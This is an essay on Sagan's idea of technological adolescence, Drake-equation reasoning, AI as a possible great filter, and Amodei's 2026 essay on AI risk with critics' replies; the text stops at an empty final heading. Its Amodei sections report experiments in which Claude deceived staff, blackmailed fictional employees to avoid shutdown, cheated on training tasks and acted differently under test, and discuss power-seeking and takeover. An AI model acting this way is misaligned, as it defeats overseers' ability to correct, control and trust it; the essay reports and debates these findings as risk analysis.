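# Surviving technological adolescence: Sagan's question and Amodei's framing of AI risk

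## Sagan's question: can a civilisation survive its technological adolescence? (1960s to 2025)

Technological adolescence is the stage at which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but not yet the restraint or the institutions to use that power safely. The phrase was popularised by Carl Sagan (1934–1996), an American astronomer at Cornell University who worked on NASA's planetary missions and presented the television series *Cosmos*. Sagan used it in his writing on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), the effort to detect artificial radio signals from other stars. He was mainly concerned about nuclear war, though he added other dangers over time. Philosophers who study the risk of human extinction later adopted the metaphor, and in January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opened an essay on powerful AI with a film scene about it.

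### The idea and the phrase

Sagan had the idea well before he had the words. In November 1961 he attended a conference at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, where the participants discussed a method for estimating how many civilisations in the Galaxy could be communicating now. The method was mainly the work of the astronomer Frank Drake, and astronomers now call it the Drake equation. Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, wrote it as a product of seven factors:

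N = R × f(p) × n(e) × f(l) × f(i) × f(c) × L

Here N is the number of communicating civilisations and R is the number of stars that form each year. The next two factors are the fraction of stars with planets and the number of suitable planets in each system. The three after that are the fractions of those planets on which life, intelligence and advanced technology arise. L is the number of years a civilisation keeps communicating. Sagan's guesses for everything except L multiplied to one tenth, so N was a tenth of L. The Galaxy therefore holds fewer than ten such civilisations at any time if they destroy themselves within a century of acquiring radio telescopes, and more than ten million if they last more than a hundred million years.

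Sagan thought it reasonable that at least a few per cent survive, and settled on an estimate of a million civilisations. He added that a civilisation which gets through its first hundred years is unlikely to destroy itself afterwards. He explained how such a society might cope with geological upheaval and the death of its sun, but said little about why it would stay safe from its own weapons. He also reported that the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner expected advice on avoiding self-destruction to be among the first things civilisations send one another.

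Sagan was using the phrase by 1978, when he wrote of "the period of technological adolescence we are now passing through" in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, an article for the May issue of *Smithsonian* magazine. It occurs twice more in *Cosmos* (1980), the book that accompanied his television series. Elsewhere he used different wording. In a commentary recorded for a re-release of the series ten years later, he asked whether humanity would come safely through "this difficult passage", at a time when some 50,000 nuclear weapons remained. The blog post *Our Technological Adolescence* transcribes this commentary, but the word "adolescence" in its title is the blogger's addition.

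Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) is about the first radio message from another civilisation. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, whole populations find hope in the Message because its senders had evidently not destroyed themselves, at least when the signal set out 26 years earlier. The question that later writers quote comes from the 1997 film. A panel is considering whether to send the astronomer Ellie Arroway to meet the senders, who live near the star Vega. One member asks what she would ask them if she had only one question. According to Movie Mistakes' *Movie Quote Quiz*, her answer ends, "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?"

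Sagan did not live to see the finished film, but he had been closely involved in it. In a December 1994 interview, which the radio programme Science Friday rebroadcast as *Looking Back At The Pale Blue Dot* (2019), he said that he and his wife, Ann Druyan, were co-writing and co-producing it. The film channel TCM credits the screenplay to James V. Hart and Michael Goldenberg, and names Druyan for the story. The credits don't show who wrote Arroway's answer, but Sagan had used its key phrase almost twenty years earlier.

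### What one message would show

Sagan had a practical reason to care about the question, since radio searches cost money and their chance of success was unknown. If humanity could learn something about its own prospects just by detecting a signal, the search was worth funding even if nobody ever decoded the signal. Sagan argued this using a fuller version of Drake's estimate, which started from the number of stars in the Galaxy instead of the rate at which they form.

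| Factor | Sagan's value | Running total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Milky Way | 400 billion | 400 billion stars |
| Fraction with planets | 1/3 | 130 billion planetary systems |
| Planets per system suitable for life | 2 | 300 billion suitable planets |
| Fraction of these on which life arises | 1/3 | 100 billion living planets |
| Fraction of these that ever produce a technical civilisation | 1/100 | 1 billion planets |
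| Fraction of the planet's lifetime during which that civilisation exists | 1/100,000,000 or 1/100 | 10 or 10 million civilisations now |

The argument depends on the last row. Earth has had radio astronomy for a few decades out of several billion years, which is less than one part in a hundred million. If that is typical, because civilisations generally destroy themselves soon after they reach this point, about ten exist at any moment. Sagan then supposed that one civilisation in a hundred survives its adolescence. If those survivors last nearly as long as their planets, which he thought possible, changing this one factor raises the estimate to ten million. He concluded that the main uncertainty in the estimate lay in economics, politics and human nature. The Planetary Society's *Cosmos with Cosmos Episode 12* recounts that the television episode also presented an optimistic and a pessimistic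 case.

Sagan said that all these values were guesses and invited readers to substitute their own. His argument about a message depends on them much less. A society slightly behind ours could not transmit because it would have no radio astronomy, and one at exactly our level would be a coincidence because civilisations stay there so briefly. The sender of any message we receive is therefore almost certainly far older than we are and has long lived with dangerous technology. Sagan argued from this that a single message, even undecoded, would prove that survival is possible.

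A message from another civilisation would refute the claim that self-destruction is inevitable, but humanity would still not know whether its own odds were good or dreadful. Only survivors transmit, so the message would not show how many civilisations had failed. If one in a million survived instead of one in a hundred, Sagan's other figures would still give about a thousand old civilisations in the Galaxy, and any of them might be the sender. The contents of the message might help more. Sagan thought an early message might contain instructions for avoiding technological disaster, much as von Hoerner had proposed, and Arroway asks for this knowledge in the film.

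### The time of perils

No message came, and in his later work Sagan looked for grounds for hope closer to home. Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, listed the dangers that humanity had made for itself: greenhouse gases, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, nuclear weapons, biological weapons improved by molecular biology, the mass extinction of other species. He thought it likely that further dangers, perhaps worse ones, were still undiscovered. Then he described what he took to be a familiar course of events on many worlds. Intelligent beings discover science and soon hold enormous powers. Some of them "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come safely through "the time of perils"; others perish. A footnote to the same passage speaks of a civilisation that has "survived its adolescence". (Sagan also used the expression "rite of passage" in the book, but for the discovery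 of extraterrestrial intelligence.)

Philosophers have since used "time of perils" for the hypothesis that the risk of extinction is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Sagan came close to stating it in his reply to the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott had assumed that we do not live at a special moment in the history of our species, and calculated that humans would last at least another 12 years and at most another 8 million, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Sagan objected that our moment is special because the power to wipe ourselves out and the power to settle other worlds have arrived within the same few centuries. He inferred that our short-term prospects are worse than Gott's method implies, but that our long-term prospects are better if we survive this period.

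The second half of that inference matters a great deal. The figures below give the chance that humanity lasts 100 centuries, and are illustrations rather than estimates.

| Risk of extinction per century | Chance of lasting 100 centuries |
|---|---|
| 10% in every century | about 0.003% |
| 10% for one century, then 1% | about 33% |
| 10% for three centuries, then 0.01% | about 72% |
| 10% for one century, then 0.01% | about 89% |

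The present danger is the same in every row. Whether extinction is nearly certain or a long future is probable depends on how far the risk falls afterwards and, to a smaller degree, how soon. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models advanced biotechnology as a standing threat. After 80 times the median survival time, only one civilisation in 10^24 is left, roughly the fraction that remains after halving a number 80 times. A civilisation that still faces a steady risk has survived by luck and has not yet passed through its technological adolescence.

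The philosopher David Thorstad pressed this objection in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). Many people who think the risk of extinction is high also believe that reducing it is overwhelmingly important, because so much future is at stake. Thorstad showed that the first belief undermines the second unless the risk will fall. If every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and the risk per century is always r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 10%, this is 9v. Eliminating this century's risk raises it to 10v, a gain of only one century's value, because the risk returns in the next century. If the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, eliminating this century's risk gains 1,000v. The case for extraordinary measures now therefore depends mostly on the claim that humanity is in a time of perils, and Thorstad found the usual arguments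 for that claim too weak to support the case.

Sagan himself argued for settling space. If there were self-sufficient communities on several worlds, a catastrophe on one would spare the others, and in the 1994 interview he called this hedging our bets. The reasoning is sound for asteroid impacts, pandemics and most wars, but weaker for dangers that can travel between worlds, such as a war among the settlements or a hostile artificial intelligence. Settlement would also be slow. Sagan told Science Friday that it would start within decades but get properly under way only over the next few centuries, so the third row of the table fits his proposal better than the fourth. Spacefaring also has its own dangers, and Sagan listed asteroid deflection among them because anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth might also push one towards it.

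Better institutions are a more promising source of safety. Scientists discovered in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, attack the ozone layer, and within fifteen years governments were putting a worldwide ban into effect. By 1992 the nuclear powers were dismantling large numbers of warheads. Sagan took heart from such cases, which show that humanity can limit a dangerous technology once it understands the danger. But each involved a known hazard controlled by fairly few producers or states, and Sagan expected new hazards to keep arriving. To keep the risk low, institutions would have to deal with each new hazard in time, including those nobody has foreseen.

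Protective technology might make that easier. Vaccines that researchers can design in days, or sensors that detect a new pathogen early, would lower the risk from many future inventions at once. But Sagan wrote that the threats and the means of countering them come from the same source and "are racing neck and neck", which, taken literally, implies constant risk. For the risk to fall, defence has to pull ahead and stay ahead. People could help bring that about by developing defensive technologies first, but the passage of time alone doesn't guarantee it.

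Another reply to Thorstad does not require the risk to fall. We do not know how dangerous our century is. If we give even odds to a constant risk of 10% per century and a constant risk of 0.01%, the chance of lasting 100 centuries is about 50%, because each century survived makes the lower risk more likely. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives little support to those who believe in a time of perils, because the long future comes from the possibility that we were never in great peril.

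Sagan considered whether society should avoid the danger by giving up advanced technology, and rejected the idea. He thought that a society that froze its knowledge would need an authoritarian elite to enforce the freeze, would eventually break down, and would meanwhile be helpless against an asteroid. But he did not object to limits on particular technologies, and by his account the civilisations that survive are the ones that impose them.

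### Teenagers and filters

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord revived the image of adolescence in *The Precipice* (2020). If the million years that a typical species lasts were a human life of eighty years, he wrote, humanity, at about 200,000 years old, would be sixteen. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI that does not follow human aims at one in ten, by far the largest from any single source. He argued that risk this high cannot last long, because humanity will either reduce it or succumb to it. He did not expect it to fall by itself, and he set out the institutions and research needed to reduce it.

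In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill compared humanity to an imprudent teenager with most of its life still ahead. A reckless teenager may die young, but may also make choices about education or character that shape the decades that follow. MacAskill was as concerned with these choices as with the risk of death. Sagan's question is only about survival, so it leaves out the possibility that a civilisation could survive its adolescence and still fix bad values in place for a very long time.

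Astronomers meanwhile returned to the question of why no other civilisations had been detected. Sagan had called each factor in the Drake equation "a kind of filter". In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever step makes lasting, detectable civilisations rare. If that step is early, such as the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. But if it comes after the invention of radio, nearly every civilisation that reached our stage has failed, and we should expect to fail too. Sagan had met an earlier form of this argument in 1978 and thought its pessimism premature because astronomers had examined fewer than a thousand stars. He accepted, however, that self-destruction would be the most likely explanation if a thorough search found nothing.

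Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposed in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that the late filter is AI. He reasoned that AI advances much faster than space travel, so every civilisation develops superintelligence (AI far beyond its makers' abilities) while it still lives on one planet. Either rival groups start a war with AI weapons that escalates beyond anyone's intentions, or a superintelligence destroys its makers. Garrett put the lifetime of a technical civilisation at 100 to 200 years. With fairly optimistic values for the other factors, the number of communicating civilisations in the Galaxy (N) is one hundredth of this lifetime in years (L). That gives one or two civilisations, which fits the silence.

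Many other explanations would also account for the Galaxy's silence. Garrett noted that biologists put the chances of life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower than his figures, and on their numbers the Galaxy would be silent whether or not AI is dangerous. Another difficulty for his proposal is that an AI that destroyed its makers would still be there, and might be easier to detect than they were. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues more generally that once a civilisation has built probes that copy themselves, a later catastrophe cannot explain why we see nothing, because the probes carry on. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that even an AI with no interest in conquest would have reason to send out inconspicuous probes or archives. Garrett wrote that a civilisation of machines would be especially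 well suited to spreading through space. He took the absence of any such civilisation as further evidence for a filter, but then the filter must destroy the machines along with their makers, and war is the only case in which he explained how that would happen.

A year later, Garrett (2025) offered a different explanation in *Blink and you'll miss it*. He replaced the lifetime of a civilisation in the Drake equation with the time during which we could detect it. This period starts when our instruments can first detect its technology and ends when that technology has advanced too far for us to recognise. Garrett assumed a millionfold improvement between the two points. If technology doubles in power every 25 years, the period lasts about 500 years; if it doubles every five years, which he thought plausible with the help of AI, the period lasts about a century. He again estimated one or two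 detectable civilisations, this time without including any extinctions in the calculation.

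## January 2026: Amodei's argument that powerful AI is a rite of passage

Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He has a background in biology and neuroscience, and he and his co-founders were among the first to document how predictably AI systems improve with more computing power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei (2026) took up Arroway's question to the aliens and argued that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote the 38-page essay to jar others and start a public debate.

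The essay is a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which described the world five to ten years after the arrival of powerful AI if everything goes right. In that world, medicine defeats most diseases, growth lifts billions of people out of poverty, and democracies grow stronger. The new essay calls that world adulthood and asks how humanity can reach it. Amodei had already seen part of the difficulty in 2024, when he expected AI to favour health and prosperity almost by its nature but saw no strong reason why it should favour democracy or peace. According to a World Economic Forum transcript of a conversation in Davos a few days before the new essay came out, he wrote the positive essay first because it was easier and more fun to write.

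His argument has five steps:

1. Powerful AI may be only one or two years away.
2. It will give humanity enormous power, and our institutions may not be mature enough to use that power safely.
3. Nobody can stop it, or slow it by much.
4. The remedies for its dangers get in one another's way.
5. The result still depends on human character and choice, and the odds are good.

### How close powerful AI is

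Amodei avoids the usual term "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and full of hype. By "powerful AI" he means a system, probably similar to today's language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person working remotely can do with a computer and an internet connection, and it can work on a task for hours, days or weeks without supervision, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A system must have all of these properties to qualify, so one that proves new theorems but needs a person to check on it every hour would not.

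Amodei gives two reasons for expecting such a system soon. The first is that AI has improved steadily for years as developers have added computing power and training tasks. Three years earlier, AI models had struggled with primary-school arithmetic; by January 2026, some of the strongest engineers he knew were leaving almost all their coding to AI. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person around four hours. The second is that AI now helps to build AI. It was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought that within one or two years a generation of models might be able to build the next one by itself.

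AI's steady improvement is documented, though Amodei concedes that it may not continue. The claim that AI will soon build its own successors is a forecast, based partly on what he has seen inside his company. In Davos he acknowledged that AI cannot speed up every part of the process, since factories still have to make the chips and training a model takes time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the stage with him and was more cautious. He stood by an earlier estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate because their answers are easier to check, and that AI may still lack one or two ingredients needed to come up with new scientific questions.

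Amodei sees a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. If Hassabis is right, the rest of the argument still holds, and humanity would have a few more years to prepare, which Amodei said he would prefer.

### Fifty million geniuses

To show why this much power is dangerous, Amodei asks his readers to imagine that 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. Each is more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or engineer, and they take ten actions in the time everyone else takes one. Amodei thinks a national security adviser reporting to the head of state would probably describe them as the most serious threat to national security in a century. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because AI systems could have motives ranging from complete obedience to something quite alien. But it lets him ask the same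 questions about AI, which people usually think of as a product, that they would ask about a new foreign power. He draws five risks from the comparison.

1. Autonomy risk. The country might have harmful aims of its own and the means to impose them on everyone else. Amodei's main defence is to train models to have a stable and decent character, guided by a written "constitution" of values, and then to check the result with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.
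2. Misuse for destruction. People with the skill to kill on a huge scale rarely want to, and most of those who want to lack the skill. An expert assistant for everyone would remove that protection, and Amodei worries most about biology. His first defence is for companies to train models to refuse such requests and to add a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers.
3. Misuse for seizing power. A government or company that controlled the country could use it for surveillance, propaganda and war. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democratic governments, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. He would deny China advanced chips and forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.
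4. Economic disruption. AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and concentrate wealth in very few hands. Displaced farm workers could move to factories, but AI would also be good at many of the new jobs. Amodei expects that governments will eventually have to redistribute the gains through taxes, and he regards most other measures as ways to buy time.
5. Indirect effects. A century of progress within a decade could bring much longer lives, new ways to alter human biology, unhealthy dependence on AI and a loss of purpose. Amodei has few specific defences here. He hopes that trustworthy AI will itself help people to foresee and prevent such problems.

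The filter against biological weapons illustrates what Amodei means by power without maturity. It accounts for almost 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Some other companies have similar filters, but at the time of the essay nothing required them to keep one, so a company could save money by dropping it. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company may recognise the danger and still have a reason to leave the cost of prevention to others.

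### Between "it cannot happen" and "it is inevitable"

Amodei discusses autonomy risk in the most detail, and he rejects two opposite views of it. One is that the danger is imaginary because AI does what its makers train it to do, so a language model is no more likely to turn on its owner than a robot vacuum cleaner is. Against this view, Amodei cites experiments. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived the company's employees and worked against their instructions. When they told it that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from other major developers often did the same.

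In a third experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left it opportunities to do so. It cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by inviting Claude to cheat, explaining that this would help them understand the tasks. Once cheating was allowed, it no longer gave Claude a reason to see itself as bad.

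Critics of such experiments say that researchers set traps and then act surprised when a model falls into them. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used the real environments in which Anthropic trains its products. The evidence is good enough to refute the claim that models cannot behave this way, but it does not show how often released models will. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei had written that nobody had yet seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions. Tests before release may not settle the matter either, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of them that it was being tested. When researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse.

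The opposite view is that a sufficiently capable AI is bound to seek power. Power is useful for almost any goal, the argument goes, so a system that learns to achieve thousands of different goals will learn to acquire power and will eventually take it from humans. Amodei attributes this view to many of the people he accuses of doomerism, his label for believing doom is inevitable or treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called some of Amodei's descriptions of more worried people a clear strawman. Amodei objects that the argument is a plausible story about incentives, not a proof, and that it assumes a model pursues one goal single-mindedly. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than that. They absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects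 among them.

Amodei's own worry is less specific. Models behave oddly for many reasons. Some of this behaviour will be persistent, coherent and destructive, and the damage will grow with the models' abilities. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or follow a moral principle to a monstrous conclusion. This argument doesn't depend on a single mechanism, so it is harder to refute than the argument from power-seeking, but it is also harder to turn into a probability, and Amodei offers no figure. He says that misalignment is a real risk and that nobody can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. In a footnote he adds that the flaws in the simple story should make people more worried about behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

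### The case against stopping

Amodei considers it "fundamentally untenable" to stop powerful AI, or even to slow it substantially, despite its dangers. He says building it takes little more than the right data and enough computing power, so if one company refuses, others will build it almost as quickly. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, autocracies would continue, because the economic and military rewards are so large and nobody could enforce an agreement to halt.

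These reasons are strongest against a single company or country stopping alone. The case against a worldwide halt depends on whether the halt could be enforced. The recipe for powerful AI may be simple, but Amodei also describes chips and the machines that make them as the greatest bottleneck to building it. If governments can use that bottleneck to deny chips to a rival, it might also help them check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. The essay does not explore that possibility, and in Davos Amodei said only that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to reach.

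### Caution against competition

Even without a halt, developers could take more care, but Amodei argues that some remedies make other dangers worse. Democracies may need AI weapons and intelligence tools to resist autocracies, but a democratic government could turn the same tools on its own citizens. An overreaction to terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. The conflict between building AI carefully and building it first most directly affects the speed of its development.

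Suppose the democracies are six months ahead of China, and their developers need another year to be confident that their most advanced system is safe. If they take the year, China overtakes them, which raises the risk of a global dictatorship. Amodei fears that whoever falls behind might never catch up, because AI that designs its own successors would let the leader pull further ahead. If the developers skip the year, they raise autonomy risk, because they may release a system they cannot control.

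To create a buffer for safety work, Amodei wants the United States and its allies to refuse to sell China chips and chip-making equipment, which would delay its progress towards powerful AI. If, for illustration, this extended the democracies' lead from six months to two years, they could spend a year on safety and still be a year ahead. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he estimated that well-enforced export controls could produce a lead of one or two years. Without them, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, which would make any slowdown essentially impossible. In the January essay, he says the buffer would last a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own advanced chips.

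The plan grew out of what Amodei called an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries, and use that lead to gain military superiority. It would then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, so that eventually even its adversaries would find it better to join than to compete. In 2024 he saw the lead mainly as a way to spread democracy, but by 2025 he also wanted to use part of it to gain time for safety research.

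A lead gives developers time for caution, but companies within the democracies would still be racing one another, and any of them could use up that time by pressing ahead. Amodei proposes to restrain them with industry standards and a common legal framework. In Davos he was more relaxed, saying that without chip sales to China the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was very confident they could work it out. That leaves out OpenAI and every other developer. The plan also depends on government support, and Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and modest regulation.

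### Limited rules instead of relinquishment

Within democracies, Amodei wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", with simple rules that impose the smallest burden necessary and become stricter as evidence of danger accumulates. He would start with transparency laws that make the leading AI companies disclose their safety practices and the problems they find. Anthropic supported two such laws, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, both of which exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Biological weapons are the one case in which he thought the time for more targeted legislation might be near.

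He favors restraint partly out of fairness, because regulation imposes costs on people who do not believe in the danger, and he allows that they may be right. He also argues that rules for a fast-changing technology are easy to get wrong, and that bad rules could discredit better ones. Anthropic had found that rules in its own voluntary safety policy often looked silly later, even though they had seemed important when the company wrote them.

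If powerful AI could arrive within two years, governments would have little time to collect the evidence, agree on what it means and pass stronger laws. Some of the evidence would come from tests, and Amodei says that models can recognise when they are being tested. In January he allowed that much more significant action might eventually be justified, and by June he was writing that transparency laws and export controls "are not enough".

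Amodei's caution about regulation also separates him from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy's article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), which profoundly affected Amodei when it appeared, warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Joy's remedy, as quoted in a news report on the website of IATP, an American policy institute, was "relinquishment": people should hold back from developing the most dangerous technologies, even if that means leaving some knowledge unsought. As a precedent, he pointed to the American government's decision to abandon biological weapons.

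Amodei accepts much of Joy's warning but disagrees about how much technology to give up and whether others would give it up too. In a footnote, he rejects the relinquishment of whole areas of technology as too pessimistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) gave a similar answer in *Promise and Peril*, within months of Joy's article, arguing that the technologies were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Amodei is open to narrower prohibitions. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks that rival states might agree on restraints against AI-assisted biological attacks, since even dictatorships do not want such attacks. Treaties already ban the development of biological weapons.

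### What is inevitable

When Amodei calls the rite of passage inevitable, he could mean the technology, the test it creates, or the result.

Amodei wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI seemed inevitable, and in 2025 he compared it to a bus that people can steer but cannot stop. In the January essay, he says that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, and arguably from the control of fire. But his reasons are mostly about profit, rivalry and the lack of any means to enforce a halt. These depend on how human institutions behave, which neither invention determined. His argument is therefore better evidence that nobody is likely to stop AI under present conditions than that nobody ever could have.

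He also asserts that the test is inevitable, which follows if AI of such power always brings serious danger. But the test is easier for a civilisation that has spent twenty years learning to control AI than for one that has spent five. Amodei assumes this in his own proposals, since the chip buffer is meant to give humanity more time to prepare.

Amodei does not think the outcome is fixed. He said in Davos, "How we handle it is not inevitable," and in the essay he calls the belief in certain doom both false and self-fulfilling. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, but he gives no number. He is encouraged by the thousands of researchers working on the problem, companies that accept commercial costs for safety, the first laws, and public concern. He also believes that humanity tends to find the strength it needs at the last minute. This is weaker evidence, because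 a species that had failed an earlier test of survival would not be here to discuss its record.

Near the end of the essay, Amodei imagines, as Sagan had, the same story on thousands of worlds. A species learns to use tools, survives industrialisation and nuclear weapons, and faces its last and hardest challenge when it learns to "shape sand into machines that think". In Sagan's version, the civilisations that survive are those that place limits on what they may do. Amodei thinks AI is "such a glittering prize" that a civilisation can hardly restrain it, and he says survival depends on a species' character and determination, "our spirit and our soul".

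## How readers answered the essay (January to August 2026)

The essay drew wide attention at once. Axios, which had an advance copy, presented it as a warning to the world, and Mowshowitz linked to a summary on X with three million views. Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026), described the warnings as mostly familiar, though some had starker language and shorter deadlines than before. Kahn found the remedies more newsworthy. Amodei had written that rich people have a duty to help with AI's economic effects, and that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He wanted companies to reassign staff instead of dismissing them, and thought that very rich companies might one day keep paying people whose work no longer had economic value. He also advised billionaires to support a well-designed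 tax, because otherwise they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

### The quarrel over "doomerism"

Some of the sharpest replies came from people who fear AI more than Amodei does. Harlan Stewart discussed the essay with podcast host Liron Shapira in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026). Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence.

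Stewart objected to the definition of doomerism as the belief that doom is inevitable. He put the chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone at 60% to 90%, rising to over 90% if somebody built it with current methods. Most of his hope comes from the chance that nobody will. If he thought doom was inevitable, he said, "I would just be relaxing." Amodei's charge that a belief in doom is self-fulfilling does not apply to him, because he believes people can still prevent the disaster and campaigns for a pause for that reason.

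Amodei's definition also covers "quasi-religious" thinking, and he acknowledges that many people have considered the risks soberly for years. He objects to the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024. In a footnote he adds that prophecies of salvation are as unhelpful as prophecies of doom. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, welcomed the advice. Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, and when he testified before Congress, members of both parties put exaggerated claims to him, such as the claim that entire jobs are about to disappear. That claim is fairly close to Amodei's own forecast for entry-level office work.

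But Amodei also applies the label beyond the loudest voices. Later in the essay he attributes the argument that AI will inevitably seek power to "many who adopt the doomerism", without naming any of them. Stewart complained that nobody could answer an accusation against unnamed people. Shapira said that Amodei had discussed the subject in depth with MIRI's researchers in 2014 and must know their best arguments. Mowshowitz found it odd for Amodei to open with a scene from *Contact* and then accuse others of sounding like science fiction.

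Mowshowitz also disputed Amodei's claim that sensational language turned the politics of AI against safety. He blamed a coordinated campaign by powerful economic interests, and the habit of dismissing a warning when disaster does not follow at once. He conceded that some campaigners had overreached. He had thought the open letter calling for a pause was a mistake, and some proposed laws would have applied to models that were too small. But he thought Amodei erred the other way by using "autonomy risks" as a gentle name for AI taking over or everyone dying, which makes the warning easy to ignore for readers who would rather not listen. The gentle tone may also be why other readers listen. Mowshowitz thought the essay had plenty of good material for people who know the basics and trust Amodei, and Stewart agreed with its broadest message, that AI is dangerous and the stakes are very high.

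### Whether a messy mind would seek power

Amodei had objected that the argument about power-seeking assumes an AI with one narrow goal, whereas real models absorb many humanlike characters. The standard example of a single-goal AI is one that wants only paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said that an AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave just as dangerously, and that people use a single goal because it makes the mechanics easier to explain.

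Mowshowitz added that power is useful even to an agent that is unsure of its goals, and to one that follows virtues or rules instead of calculating consequences. He expects the humanlike quirks of current models to disappear as the models become more capable. Shapira argued that power helps plans succeed no matter who makes them, so studying the personality of today's Claude reveals little about later systems. He also warned that good character alone might not be enough, because someone could ask a friendly and extremely capable Claude to write a program as intelligent as itself, perhaps one file at a time to hide the purpose, and that program might not inherit Claude's character. Stewart was less worried because he expected a sufficiently capable AI to avoid making anything that conflicted with its values, but he asked what those values would really be.

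Amodei's position holds up in part, because a trained system will not necessarily seek power even though power may help with almost any task. An AI that has to fix a program could improve its chances by seizing more computers, but training can lead it simply to fix the program. Amodei similarly says that training can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve. The main disagreement is about whether such habits would last in systems far more capable than any human, and experiments on current models cannot settle that. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei barely considers such systems. He argued that a country of geniuses would work on AI as well as on medicine, so the geniuses would not stay at human level for long.

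### How much evidence is enough

Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic had written that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In January 2026 Amodei made much stronger action depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", so a lack of evidence, which had been a reason for caution, became a reason to wait. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can reasonably hold itself to a stricter standard than it asks governments to impose. The 2023 statement concerned Anthropic's own conduct, while Amodei was writing mainly about laws that would bind everyone.

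Shapira and Stewart made the more practical complaint that Amodei never says what evidence would be enough. Stewart wanted people who would lose a fortune by stopping to commit to a threshold in advance, because they can always persuade themselves that the danger is not yet great enough. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had previously used the case for "surgical" rules against SB 1047, a California safety bill that he considered already surgical.

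Frazier defended the demand for evidence with an example. Legislators in Utah and Washington wanted AI companion services to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they were using AI. He said it was unclear whether the reminders would work, and feared that users would learn to ignore all notices, including important ones. He proposed that legislators collect data on each law's effects and set a date for it to expire.

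This is a good reason not to write detailed rules too early, but it is not a reason to put off deciding what should trigger action. A legislature could decide now that any model caught deceiving its developer's monitors must pass an outside audit before release. The rule would place little burden on developers until one of them caught such a model. Mowshowitz wanted governments at least to build the capacity to slow development later, and criticised Amodei for not discussing it.

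### The builder's warning

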